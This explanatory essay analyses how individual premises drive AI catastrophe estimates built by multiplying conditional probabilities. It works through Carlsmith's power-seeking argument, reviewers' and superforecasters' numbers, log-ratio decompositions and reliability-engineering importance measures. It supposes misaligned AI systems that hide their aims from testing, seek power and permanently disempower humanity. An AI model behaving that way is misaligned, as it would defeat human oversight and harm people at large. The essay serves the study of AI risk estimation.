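# How individual premises affect AI catastrophe estimates made by multiplying probabilities

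## Catastrophe probability as a product of steps

Some people estimate the risk from artificial intelligence by multiplying probabilities. They break one path to catastrophe into a sequence of claims that must all be true for that path to occur, and give each claim a probability assuming the earlier claims are true. The product is the probability of the whole path. Each claim is a step (or premise) of the argument, and the full sequence is a chain.

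Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates the probability of catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of six steps. Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, got a total of about 5%. More than thirty other people have given their own probabilities for the steps, though some of their answers are incomplete. A couple of their totals were above 50%, and a few were so low that the highest total is millions of times the lowest. Which steps explain the gap between two people's totals depends on their numbers and on how one measures the distance between two probabilities, which people also disagree about.

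### Conditional probability and the chain rule

A conditional probability is the probability that one thing is true, assuming another is true. It is usually written P(B | A), which is read as "the probability of B given A".

Take a traveller who has to change trains. Her first train runs late on 30% of days. When it is late, she misses her connection half the time. When she misses the connection, there is a 20% chance that no later train runs and she spends the night in the wrong town. The probability of all three is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.03, or 3%. The general form is the chain rule:

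P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

This calculation is exact even if the events are not independent, because the conditional probabilities already account for the dependence, provided that the estimator actually conditions each one on the earlier steps. Suppose the traveller misses her connection on 16% of all days, late or not. Someone who uses 16% instead of 50% for the middle step gets about 1%, a third of the right answer, because the 16% also covers the days when she is on time.

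The product also covers only one way the outcome can happen. The traveller could spend the night in the wrong town because her second train breaks down, and the 3% does not include that possibility.

Suppose a second traveller considering the same journey agrees about the 50%, but thinks the first train is late on only 15% of days and puts the chance of there being no later train at 4%. His estimate is 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.003, a tenth of hers. Their figures differ by a factor of 2 on the first step, 1 on the second (they agree) and 5 on the third, and 2 × 1 × 5 = 10.

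### Logarithms and odds

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which makes it easier to compare how much each factor contributes to the whole. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to get that number, so log 100 = 2 and log 0.01 = −2. For any positive a and b, log(a × b) = log a + log b, and log(a ÷ b) = log a − log b. The two travellers differ by a factor of 10, which is 1 on the log scale. The first step contributes 0.30 of that (≈ log 2), the second contributes nothing, and the third contributes 0.70 (≈ log 5).

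Dividing one person's estimate by another's and taking the logarithm gives their log ratio. In any chain, the log ratios of the steps add up to the log ratio of the totals. Changing the base of the logarithm multiplies every log ratio by the same factor, so the proportions between them don't change.

On a logarithmic scale, moving from 10% to 1% is the same distance as moving from 1% to 0.1%, although the first move is 9 percentage points and the second is 0.9. Zero has no logarithm. As a probability shrinks towards zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so a person who assigns 0% to a step is infinitely far from everyone who assigns it a higher probability.

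The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, p/(1 − p). A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, 50% is 1 to 1, and 95% is 19 to 1. The odds and the probability are nearly equal when the probability is small, but near certainty the odds grow much faster. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies the probability by 1.1 and the odds by 11.

The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, has the same size but opposite sign for a probability and its complement, so 95% becomes +1.28 and 5% becomes −1.28. Logarithms of the probabilities themselves lack this symmetry. However, the chain rule applies only to probabilities, so multiplying the odds of each step does not give the odds of the whole chain. For example, two steps at 50% each have odds of 1, and the product of those odds is 1, but the probability of both steps is 25%, or odds of 1 to 3.

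### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith made his report public in April 2021, and the step values date from then. The argument is about what he calls APS systems. These have advanced capabilities, meaning that they beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They also do agentic planning, which means they use models of the world to make and carry out plans towards objectives. Finally, they have strategic awareness, meaning that those models represent reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining power over people. For this argument, such a system is misaligned if it seeks power over humans in ways that nobody intended.

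All six steps carry the deadline of 2070, and each supposes that the steps above it are true.

| Step | Claim | Carlsmith's value (2021) | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
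| High-impact failures | Some APS systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage altogether | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

On the log scale the six values sum to −1.29, which is the logarithm of 5.1%.

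The 65% for timelines is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which draws on investigations at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion. He encouraged readers with other forecasts to use their own number. He gave the incentives premise 80%, and most of the remaining 20% covers the possibility that planning and strategic awareness are less useful than they seem, and that collections of narrow, specialised systems do the work instead.

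He had more trouble with the step on alignment difficulty. He expected a fully aligned system to be very hard to build, but avoiding the problem in this step only requires that a system not seek power in the circumstances it will meet. Developers may be able to limit both the system's abilities and those circumstances. He also expected ordinary testing to expose many bad systems before anyone deployed them, unless the systems hid their aims.

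The fourth step requires a trillion dollars of damage in 2021 dollars, about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expected a good number of smaller failures to come first and serve as warnings, and his 35% probability against the step partly reflects the chance that people respond to them well. He gives disempowerment only 40% because losing human control over everything would still go far beyond a trillion dollars of damage.

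He admitted that he had not thought much about the last step. He loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. A reader who thinks the AI systems in charge might create a good future could reasonably give this step a probability well below 95%.

When Carlsmith used low-end and high-end values for all the steps, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. Like the traveller's 3%, the product is a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe by 2070 even if one of the steps didn't hold. For instance, somebody might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases, though he called that adjustment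 especially unprincipled.

The number of steps is also a choice. In an appendix, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, assigned them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He had tried to keep his numbers consistent, so the match is weak evidence on the separate objection that long chains of premises bias the total downward.

Carlsmith's total has since gone up. In a May 2022 note, he put it above 10%. In November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic will destroy the entire future of the human species. That figure has no 2070 deadline, so it isn't quite the same quantity. He didn't assign new values to the six steps in either place. His 2021 steps therefore multiply to at most half of the total he held a year later, and any comparison with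 other people's steps uses his 2021 estimates.

### The reviewers and the superforecasters

Open Philanthropy asked a number of people to review the draft report and put their own probabilities on the premises. Twelve allowed publication, two of them anonymously. The other ten were Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ben Levinstein, Eli Lifland, Neel Nanda, Nate Soares, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace.

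The reviewers were not chosen at random. Open Philanthropy approached some because it expected them to disagree with Carlsmith, in one direction or the other, and wanted the best objections. Others came through an academic institute or in various other ways, and hearing from mainstream machine-learning researchers was not a priority. The reviews also came at different times, with Carlsmith adding Lifland's in October 2022 and Levinstein's in July 2023.

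Only nine of the twelve reviewers gave a usable number for every step. Soares merged several premises and gave three numbers in all. Wallace left out the catastrophe step. One of the anonymous reviewers skipped alignment difficulty and gave mostly upper or lower bounds for the rest.

The second set comes from Good Judgment, a company that runs panels of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions. Open Philanthropy also paid for this work. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, each completed nearly the same survey alone. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where superforecasters could challenge one another and revise their forecasts, and others joined in. It reopened the questions in May 2023 for a last round and took the median of everyone's final forecast.

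| Step | Median, working alone (September 2022) | Group median (May 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% |
| Total, as the forecasters gave it | 0.3% | 1% |
| Product of the six medians | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The second column includes newcomers, so the two columns do not show the same 21 people changing their minds. The last two rows also differ, and in opposite directions. The product of the medians for each step need not equal the median of people's totals, because the person with the median answer on one step is usually not the person with the median answer on the next. The product may not match anyone's total. For example, three people might estimate two steps at 100% and 20%, 20% and 100%, and 20% and 20%. The median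 for each step is 20%, so the medians multiply to 4%, but two of the three people have a total of 20%.

Another reason for the mismatch, which also affects the reviewers, is that some totals in both sets are not products. Some people gave a direct estimate, meaning a total they did not calculate from their steps. Kokotajlo's six values multiply to 44%, but he put the overall probability at 65%. One superforecaster's steps multiply to 0.4%, but the same person stated a total of 15%. Another gave the total as "20% or around 0%". An analysis of the steps can explain only the product, so when the two numbers differ this much, one has to say which is being discussed.

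Some superforecasters did not give a single, exact probability for every step. One left out a step and gave only upper limits for some others. Another entered 0.0% for disempowerment, which has no logarithm and may be a true zero or a small number rounded down. A third answered each question twice, using two interpretations of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged the two forecasts.

The wording of the first step may also have shifted the answers. The May 2023 group gave an 80% chance that APS systems would become possible and affordable by 2070, but only a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by then. The two thresholds differ, so both numbers can be right, but 40 percentage points is a large gap to explain by definitions alone.

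Both sets are historical records of opinion, not current forecasts. The superforecasters gave their solo answers before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and the group's last round was in spring 2023. Both sets are still useful for studying how people with the same list of steps come to disagree.

The reviewers' totals range from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to over 77% (Soares), a ratio of nearly four million, or 6.6 orders of magnitude. Among the superforecasters who worked alone, the highest total was 15%, excluding one answer that was either 20% or nothing. Their lowest total above zero was 0.000002%, a tenth of Thorstad's.

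## The case for comparing estimates by ratio

Carlsmith's six values multiply to 5.1%, Kokotajlo's to 43.5%, and Thorstad's to 0.000022%. Carlsmith's estimate is only 5 percentage points above Thorstad's and 38 below Kokotajlo's, but by ratio it is much closer to Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's estimate is about 8 times Carlsmith's, while Carlsmith's is about 230,000 times Thorstad's.

Percentage points and ratios are both correct ways to compare estimates, but they suit different purposes. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention should care about percentage points, because halving a 40% risk removes a hundred times as much expected harm as halving a 0.4% risk. Someone who wants to know which steps explain the gap between two people's estimates has reason to prefer ratios, because the totals come from multiplication. Halving the probability of any step halves the total, whatever the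 other probabilities are, whereas lowering it by 10 percentage points changes the total by an amount that depends on the other steps.

### Every step has the same elasticity

Let P be the total and p₁ to pₙ the probabilities of the n steps, each conditional on the earlier ones:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln P = ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ

Here ln is the natural logarithm, whose base is e, about 2.718. It is useful because a small change in ln x nearly equals the proportional change in x. When x rises by 1%, ln x rises by about 0.01.

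Every step appears in the sum once, with the same weight as the others. If p₃ rises by 1% and the other steps stay where they are, ln p₃ rises by about 0.01, ln P rises by the same amount, and P rises by 1%. Economists call this kind of sensitivity an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in an output per one percent change in an input. Calculus gives the same answer. The derivative of the total with respect to one step is the product of all the other steps, which is P/pᵢ. Multiplying it by pᵢ/P converts absolute changes into proportional ones:

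elasticity of step i = (P/pᵢ) × (pᵢ/P) = 1

An elasticity usually describes only small changes, but in a chain of multiplied probabilities it also holds for large ones, because P is proportional to the probability of each step. Halving Carlsmith's probability for the timelines step, from 65% to 32.5%, lowers his total from 5.1% to 2.6%. Halving the catastrophe step instead, from 95% to 47.5%, gives the same total, so it doesn't matter whether a step comes early or late in the chain.

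This assumes that one step changes and the rest don't. Such a change is always coherent, since the chain rule allows any combination of conditional probabilities between 0 and 1. But real evidence rarely affects only one step. Someone who learns that alignment is harder than expected would probably also raise the probability of high-impact failures, so the total would grow by a larger factor than the alignment step did. The elasticity of 1 follows from multiplication and doesn't describe how a person's beliefs depend on one another.

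### Why the least likely steps can still matter most

When changes are measured in percentage points, the total is most sensitive to the step with the lowest probability. The sensitivity to each step is P/pᵢ, where P is the total and pᵢ is the step's probability. Adding one point to Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty adds 0.128 points to his total, while adding one point to his 95% for catastrophe adds only 0.054. This seems to support many people's first thought, that the least likely step matters most.

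The two results are consistent because a percentage point is a larger proportional change to a small number. Suppose one policy would lower the estimate for alignment difficulty from 40% to 30%, and another would lower the estimate for incentives from 80% to 70%. Both remove 10 points, but that is a quarter of the alignment estimate and only an eighth of the incentives estimate. The total falls to 3.9% with the alignment policy and 4.5% with the incentives policy. If each policy cut its estimate by a quarter, either one would lower the total to 3.9%.

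Probabilities also stop at 100%, so raising a step with probability pᵢ can multiply the total by at most 1/pᵢ, which is that step's headroom. A step at 40% has headroom of 2.5, so making it certain would raise Carlsmith's total to 12.8%. Making the catastrophe step certain would raise it only to 5.4%, because that step is already at 95%. The six headrooms multiply to 19.5, the factor that would raise his total to 100%. On a log scale, the two 40% steps together account for 62% of that increase, and the catastrophe step for less than 2%.

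People usually change their view of a step because of evidence. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence that is twice as probable if the claim is true therefore doubles the odds, whether they started at 2 to 3 (40%) or 19 to 1 (95%). Equally strong pieces of evidence shift the log-odds by equal amounts.

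To see what such a shift does to the total, write L for the log-odds of a step, ln(p/(1 − p)). As L changes, p changes at the rate p(1 − p). Dividing by p gives the rate at which ln p changes:

change in ln P per unit of L = 1 − pᵢ

A small shift in a step's log-odds changes ln P by about 0.6 times the shift if the step's probability is 40%, and by about 0.05 times the shift if it is 95%, a twelvefold difference. Larger shifts need an exact formula because 1 − p changes as p does. Doubling the odds turns p into 2p/(1 + p), which multiplies the total by 2/(1 + p). Halving the odds multiplies the total by 1/(2 − p).

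| Carlsmith's steps | Value | Points added to the total per added point | Headroom | Effect of doubling the odds | Effect of halving the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty, disempowerment | 40% | 0.128 | 2.50 | × 1.43 | × 0.63 |
| Timelines, high-impact failures | 65% | 0.079 | 1.54 | × 1.21 | × 0.74 |
| Incentives | 80% | 0.064 | 1.25 | × 1.11 | × 0.83 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 0.054 | 1.05 | × 1.03 | × 0.95 |

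So the weakest-link intuition is right that evidence of a given strength changes the total most when it applies to the least likely step, whether it raises or lowers that step's probability. The intuition is much less useful when all the steps are unlikely. Below about 10%, 1 − p is close to 1, so doubling the odds of any step nearly doubles the total.

A step can fall without limit on the log scale. The first halving of the odds on a 95% step lowers the total by only 5%, but the fifth, which takes the step from 54% to 37%, lowers it by 31%. After enough halvings, each further one cuts the total nearly in half. A step that one person considers almost settled can therefore be a large source of disagreement with someone else. Raising Carlsmith's catastrophe step to 100% would increase his total by only 5%, but lowering it to the superforecasters' final median of 40% would cut his total by more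 than half, to 2.2%.

### Splitting a gap between two people

Elasticity describes changes to one person's numbers. A comparison of two people, A and B, uses their log ratios:

log(P_A/P_B) = log(p₁A/p₁B) + log(p₂A/p₂B) + … + log(pₙA/pₙB)

Each term on the right contains only the two people's values for one step. Dividing that term by the log ratio of the totals gives the step's share of the gap. The shares add up to 100%, with nothing left over for interactions between steps.

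Percentage points have no equally natural split. Take the two travellers again. The 2.7 points between their estimates of 3% and 0.3% come entirely from the late first train (30% against 15%) and the lack of a later train (20% against 4%). One way to divide it is to convert her estimate into his one value at a time:

| Order of replacement | Due to the late first train | Due to no later train |
|---|---|---|
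| Late first train replaced first | 1.5 points (56%) | 1.2 points (44%) |
| No later train replaced first | 0.3 points (11%) | 2.4 points (89%) |
| Log ratio, either order | 30% | 70% |

Replacing the late-train value halves the total, a drop of 1.5 points if the total is still 3% and 0.3 points if it is already 0.6%. No fact about trains makes either order of replacement more correct.

Economists have the same difficulty when they divide a change in an aggregate among its causes. De Boer (2007) reports a proof by Dietzenbacher and Los that n factors allow n! elementary additive decompositions, all theoretically equivalent. For Carlsmith's six steps, that is 720 decompositions. Averaging over all the orders gives the late train 0.9 of the 2.7 points, or 33%. This removes the arbitrary order, but the average is itself a convention. Using logarithms requires no such convention, and apart from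 the choice of base, the logarithm is the only continuous scale that turns every product into a sum.

The additive methods do have one advantage, which is that they can handle zeros, such as the 0.0% that one superforecaster entered for disempowerment.

Shares are also hard to interpret when two totals are close, and they are undefined when the totals are equal. One of the anonymous reviewers, a software engineer on an AI research team, gave values of 90%, 50%, 80%, 10%, 90% and 70%, which multiply to 2.3%. Carlsmith's total is only 2.3 times as high, but the two disagree substantially about every step. The engineer was more worried than Carlsmith about timelines, alignment difficulty and disempowerment, and much less worried about high-impact failures. High-impact failures therefore have a share of 229% and disempowerment a share of −99%, where a negative share means that the step narrows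 the gap between the totals. The six shares still add up to 100%, but they are nearly useless as a description of the disagreement. The step ratios (6.5 for high-impact failures, 2.25 in the other direction for disempowerment) are easier to understand.

### Kokotajlo and Thorstad

The method works best when the totals are far apart, as they are for these two reviewers.

| Step | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Difference in points | Ratio | Share of the log gap |
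|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 77% | 75% | 2 | 1.03 | 0.2% |
| Incentives | 90% | 20% | 70 | 4.5 | 10% |
| Alignment difficulty | 75% | 0.1% | 74.9 | 750 | 46% |
| High-impact failures | 90% | 30% | 60 | 3 | 8% |
| Disempowerment | 95% | 0.5% | 94.5 | 190 | 36% |
| Catastrophe | 98% | 98% | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Product | 43.5% | 0.000022% | 43.5 | about 2 million | 100% |

Differences in percentage points are a poor guide to each premise's share of the gap between the two totals. Thorstad and Kokotajlo are 70 points apart on incentives and 75 on alignment difficulty. Replacing Kokotajlo's 90% for incentives with Thorstad's 20% divides the total by 4.5, while replacing Kokotajlo's 75% for alignment difficulty with Thorstad's 0.1% divides it by 750. Disempowerment has the widest difference in points but only the second-largest share of the gap.

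If Thorstad adopted Kokotajlo's value for alignment difficulty and kept his other values, his total would rise to about 0.017%. If he also adopted Kokotajlo's value for disempowerment, it would be 3.1%, not far below Carlsmith's total. The remaining factor of 14 between him and Kokotajlo would come almost entirely from their different values for incentives and high-impact failures.

These steps match the two reviewers' written objections. Thorstad wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would tend to seek power because power helps with most goals. He was also sceptical of permanent disempowerment. Kokotajlo expected alignment to be difficult and thought disempowerment was very likely once high-impact failures had occurred.

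Dividing the gap between Kokotajlo's and Thorstad's estimates into percentage points per step would be almost uninformative, because a step's share depends heavily on when it is changed. If we replace Kokotajlo's numbers with Thorstad's one at a time, alignment difficulty accounts for 99.9% of the 43.5-point gap if replaced first, but 0.04% if replaced last. Changing any one of the four steps on which they differ substantially to Thorstad's value would lower Kokotajlo's total by at least 29 points, whereas raising any one step in Thorstad's estimate to Kokotajlo's value would add less than 0.02 points.

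The log shares also have a weakness, because they depend heavily on the smallest estimates. If Thorstad had written 1% for alignment difficulty instead of 0.1%, that step's share would have dropped from 46% to 35%, and disempowerment would have become the largest source of disagreement, at 43%. The two answers differ by only 0.9 of a percentage point, and a reviewer filling in a form may not have meant to distinguish between them so exactly.

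Some readers doubted that anyone should write such numbers. In the comments under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, one person responded to Thorstad's total by telling the reviewers to practise calibration, meaning to check whether things they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Someone replied that extreme probabilities are fine in principle, since anyone who spreads belief over millions of possibilities has to give most of them very little, but also found some of the numbers ridiculous. Someone in the thread suggested that people should be more hesitant about very low values in a conjunction than about very high ones. The arithmetic partly supports this. Writing 99.9% when 90% would be right raises the total by 11%, while writing 0.1% when 10% would be right lowers it a hundredfold. A very low value can still be right, but it needs a better argument.

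When we compare two answers by ratio, we also assume that both people answered the same question. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith says he gives numbers partly to make disagreement more productive, but warns that people who disagree about one of his imprecise premises may have different things in mind. The factor of 750 could therefore partly reflect a difference in how the two men read the alignment premise, though we can't tell how much from their numbers.

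Kokotajlo's direct estimate of 65% raises a smaller problem. It is 1.5 times the product of his step probabilities, and no step accounts for that extra factor. This hardly matters when the totals being compared differ by a factor of about 2 million, but it would account for most of the difference between two people whose totals differed by a factor of 2.

### The same result in reliability engineering

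Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear plants have long had to rank the factors in a product of probabilities. They often use a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident (the top event) back to the individual failures (basic events) that could cause it. An AND gate means that all the events feeding into it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one is enough. A chain like Carlsmith's corresponds to a single AND gate, with conditional probabilities in place of independent ones.

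Engineers rank basic events using several kinds of numbers called importance measures. In *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures*, Borgonovo (2006) explains how the main ones relate to one another. The last column of this table applies his definitions to a chain of n steps.

| Measure | Meaning | Value for step i of a chain |
|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum | Change in risk per unit change in the event's probability | P/pᵢ |
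| Criticality | The same, in proportional terms (the economists' elasticity) | 1 |
| Fussell-Vesely | Fraction of the risk that involves the event | 1 |
| Risk achievement worth | Risk if the event is certain, divided by present risk | 1/pᵢ (headroom) |
| Differential | The event's part of a small overall change in risk | 1/n if all steps change by the same proportion |

The Fussell-Vesely measure relies on minimal cut sets. A cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the top event, and it is minimal if removing any one event would stop it from being a cut set. According to the software company PTC's *Fussell-Vesely Importance* page, a tree with a single AND gate has just one cut set, which contains every event. All of the risk therefore involves every event, so each has a Fussell-Vesely value of 1, which is equivalent to the elasticity result.

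Borgonovo also shows that ranking events by the Birnbaum measure amounts to assuming that all of their probabilities change by the same small absolute amount, while ranking by criticality amounts to assuming that they all change by the same proportion. The two rankings can differ greatly. Borgonovo compared them for 20 basic events from a published nuclear-plant model, using fictitious probabilities because the originals were not available. The event ranked first by criticality was seventh by Birnbaum, and the event ranked fifteenth by criticality was first by Birnbaum. A rank correlation that emphasises the top of the list was −0.32, so the rankings tended to reverse each other. The numbers are only an illustration, but dividing by a very small probability makes an event look important here just as it does in Carlsmith's chain.

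Neither Birnbaum nor criticality importance extends to a group of events, so neither can measure how much two steps matter together. Borgonovo and Apostolakis (2001) introduced the differential measure for this purpose in *A new importance measure for risk-informed decision making*. It divides the small change in risk due to one event by the change due to all of them, so the values add up to 1 and the value of a group is the sum of its members' values. In Carlsmith's chain, every step has a value of one sixth if all the probabilities change by the same proportion. If they all change by the same number of percentage points, the value is 24% for each of the 40% steps and 10% for the catastrophe step.

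The log-ratio split extends this measure to large changes. If we move from Thorstad's values to Kokotajlo's in many small moves, each covering the same fraction of every step's log ratio, the differential importance of alignment difficulty is 46% at each move and that of disempowerment is 36%. These are the same as their shares of the whole gap, and they add up to a joint share of 82%.

Adding shares also helps when people disagree about how finely to divide the argument. *A model-based approach to AI existential risk* presents an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument, and a comment below it describes a workshop where several participants wanted to split the model's alignment premise into one claim about how likely developers are to build misaligned APS systems and another about how hard aligned ones are to make. If Kokotajlo and Thorstad each split the premise this way, and each person's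 two new probabilities multiplied to their original one, the two new shares would add up to the original 46% and no other step's share would change.

Engineering models also show when the elasticities stop being equal. Most fault trees contain OR gates as well as AND gates, so some of the risk bypasses some of the events. If the one or two percentage points Carlsmith would have added for other routes all came from developers who build APS systems without a strong incentive, the incentives step would have a Fussell-Vesely value of only 0.72 to 0.84, because it would be involved in only 72% to 84% of the total risk. Any step that both routes require would keep a value of 1.

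A single chain of probabilities becomes less informative as a model includes more routes to catastrophe. For this reason, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reject a universal formula that multiplies factors such as capability, autonomy and access. They distinguish autonomous misalignment, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment, which need not share causes or safeguards. Misuse, for example, can do severe harm through a system with little autonomy. Their objection applies to using one product for all AI risk, but not to comparing two people's estimates of the same route, such as those from Carlsmith's reviewers.

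Borgonovo warns that calculating risk achievement worth by setting an event's probability to 1 and leaving everything else unchanged is a shortcut. If the events depend on one another, the analyst should also adjust the other probabilities. The same warning applies equally to headroom. In Carlsmith's chain, part of this adjustment is already made, because the probabilities of later steps are conditional on the earlier ones being true. The probabilities of earlier steps could still need revision. For instance, proof that disempowerment would follow from high-impact failures might also be evidence about how capable APS systems would be and how soon anyone could build them.

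Engineers have also used the log scale for uncertainty. In *A Robust Measure of Uncertainty Importance*, Iman and Hora (1990) discuss three ways to measure how much one event contributes to uncertainty about an accident's frequency. One is the expected reduction in variance (the average squared distance from the mean) if that event's uncertainty were resolved. Another is the same quantity calculated on the logarithm of the frequency, and the third uses shifts in the quantiles of the distribution. They find that each has advantages and disadvantages. The log version is especially simple for a pure product if the uncertainties about the steps are independent, because the variance of ln P is then the sum of the variances of the ln pᵢ, and resolving one step removes exactly its own term.

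*Development and evaluation of an uncertainty importance measure in fault tree analysis* (Cho and Yum, 1997) assumes that each event's probability follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This assumption is convenient for multiplying probabilities, and reasonable when failures are rare, because their probabilities are far below 100%. It suits AI arguments less well, since most of Carlsmith's steps have probabilities much closer to 100%. A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, so it would put a good part of the uncertainty about a 95% step above 100%.

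### Uses in work on AI risk

Carlsmith's argument has attracted a fair amount of modelling, but few analyses of AI risk explicitly use importance measures. Analyses that use logarithms to split the gap between two named people's estimates step by step are even harder to find.

The closest work builds models in which such a calculation would be easy. *A model-based approach to AI existential risk*, from the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project, presents a model in which readers can enter their own values for Carlsmith's steps and see the resulting estimate. The article notes that two experts in this field may well give 15% and 80% for the same probability, which would be uncommon for two meteorologists forecasting rain. The model therefore represents variation among experts separately from uncertainty about the outcome. If two experts disagree by that much on one step in a chain and agree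 on the rest, their totals differ by a factor of 5.3. A thesis chapter, *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, argues for turning Carlsmith's premises into a Bayesian network, a diagram of claims linked by conditional probabilities, partly because separate premises suit sensitivity analysis.

Bates comes closer to describing the asymmetry between low and high values in *Dissolving AI Risk*. He argues that when conditional probabilities are multiplied, the chance of a low-risk result is the chance that any one of them is low. One very small probability makes the product very small, but a single probability near 100% can't make it large. Bates applies this to uncertainty about each step, not to the difference between two people's estimates.

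*Why They Disagree* (2025) studies disagreement directly, but sorts it by kind of claim. For existential risk, it covers 7,477 pairs. Causal claims make up 40% of the roots of disagreement but 29% of all premises, and forecasts make up 26% of the roots but 11% of premises. Factual claims are less common among the roots (19%) than among the premises (39%). This fits the two reviewers, who differ most on whether power-seeking would arise and whether it would succeed. But these percentages reflect how often each kind of claim divides people, so a step on which two people differ by a factor of 750 counts the same as one on which they differ by a factor of 2.

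## The case that uncertainty about the steps makes low risk more likely

Bates, whose background is in health economics, used the asymmetry between very low and very high step values to argue that AI catastrophe is less likely than most people who worry about it believe. In his essay, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022 under the name Froolow, he put the risk from an out-of-control AI at 1.6% and thought the true risk was more likely than not below 3%.

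Six steps at 60% each multiply to 4.7%. In one of Bates's examples, one step drops to 10% and another rises to 100%, which lowers the total to about 1.3%. Three of the other four steps would also have to become certain before the total passed 4.7% again. Bates suspected that people miss this because they expect high and low errors to cancel, as a factory worker's good days make up for the bad ones.

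He wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that put the risk at 15% if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is invented. The fund had given 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to change its direction. He was later among the winners of Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest. That contest was meant to surface new considerations, so winning doesn't mean the judges accepted his number.

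### Drawing estimates at random

The method comes from the search for extraterrestrial life. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) asked whether we should be surprised that nobody has detected another civilisation in a galaxy with hundreds of billions of stars. Astronomers usually approach this question with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to estimate how many detectable civilisations the galaxy contains. These include the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins, and how long a detectable civilisation lasts. Most researchers enter one best guess for each factor, and 64% of the published totals are above 100 civilisations.

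Sandberg and colleagues collected the published estimates of every factor, picked one at random for each, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. The resulting totals had a mean of 53 million civilisations and a median of 100, but 30% of them were below one. Some very low published estimates stretch the low end of the distribution over more than 30 orders of magnitude. When the researchers replaced the published estimates with their own judgement of the scientific uncertainty, the share below one rose to 52%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the origin of life, whose probability they considered uncertain over at least 200 orders of magnitude, compared with less than one for the star formation rate.

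They also give a toy example. Nine factors each lie between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely, and their product is the chance that a civilisation arises at each of 100 billion stars. Someone who used 0.1 for every factor would expect 100 civilisations and would give an empty galaxy a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁴. Drawing the factors at random leaves the galaxy empty 21% of the time, yet the mean number of civilisations is still 100 because each factor averages 0.1.

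Bates expected AI risk to behave the same way because it is also estimated by multiplying uncertain conditional probabilities. He acknowledged that these probabilities are probably uncertain over fewer orders of magnitude than some of the Drake factors.

### The survey

The Future Fund asked only about systems out of human control, on the assumption that AGI would exist. Carlsmith's numbers didn't fit that question, so Bates ran his own survey. He dropped the timelines step and the 2070 deadline. He also separated loss of control from misuse by adding a step in which nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task.

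He recruited 42 people through LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and the blog Astral Codex Ten, and 14 of them described themselves as experts, fully or marginally. To get the averages below, he averaged people's log-odds and converted the result back into a probability (the geometric mean of odds). The last two columns show the log-ratio split of the gap between the groups.

| Step | All 42 | 14 experts | Ratio | Share of the gap |
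|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | 97.2% | 95.1% | 0.98 | −5% |
| Alignment difficulty | 72.8% | 75.6% | 1.04 | 8% |
| No deliberate catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% | 1.11 | 23% |
| High-impact failures | 85.1% | 85.9% | 1.01 | 2% |
| Disempowerment | 57.0% | 75.9% | 1.33 | 62% |
| Catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% | 1.04 | 10% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% | 1.58 | 100% |

The disempowerment step accounts for 62% of the gap between the experts and the whole group. If the whole group had matched the experts on that step alone, its product would have risen from 18.7% to 24.9%. Bates came to a similar conclusion without using logarithms, writing that this step seems to drive almost all of the difference. That slightly overstates its share, because the step on deliberate tasks contributes nearly a quarter.

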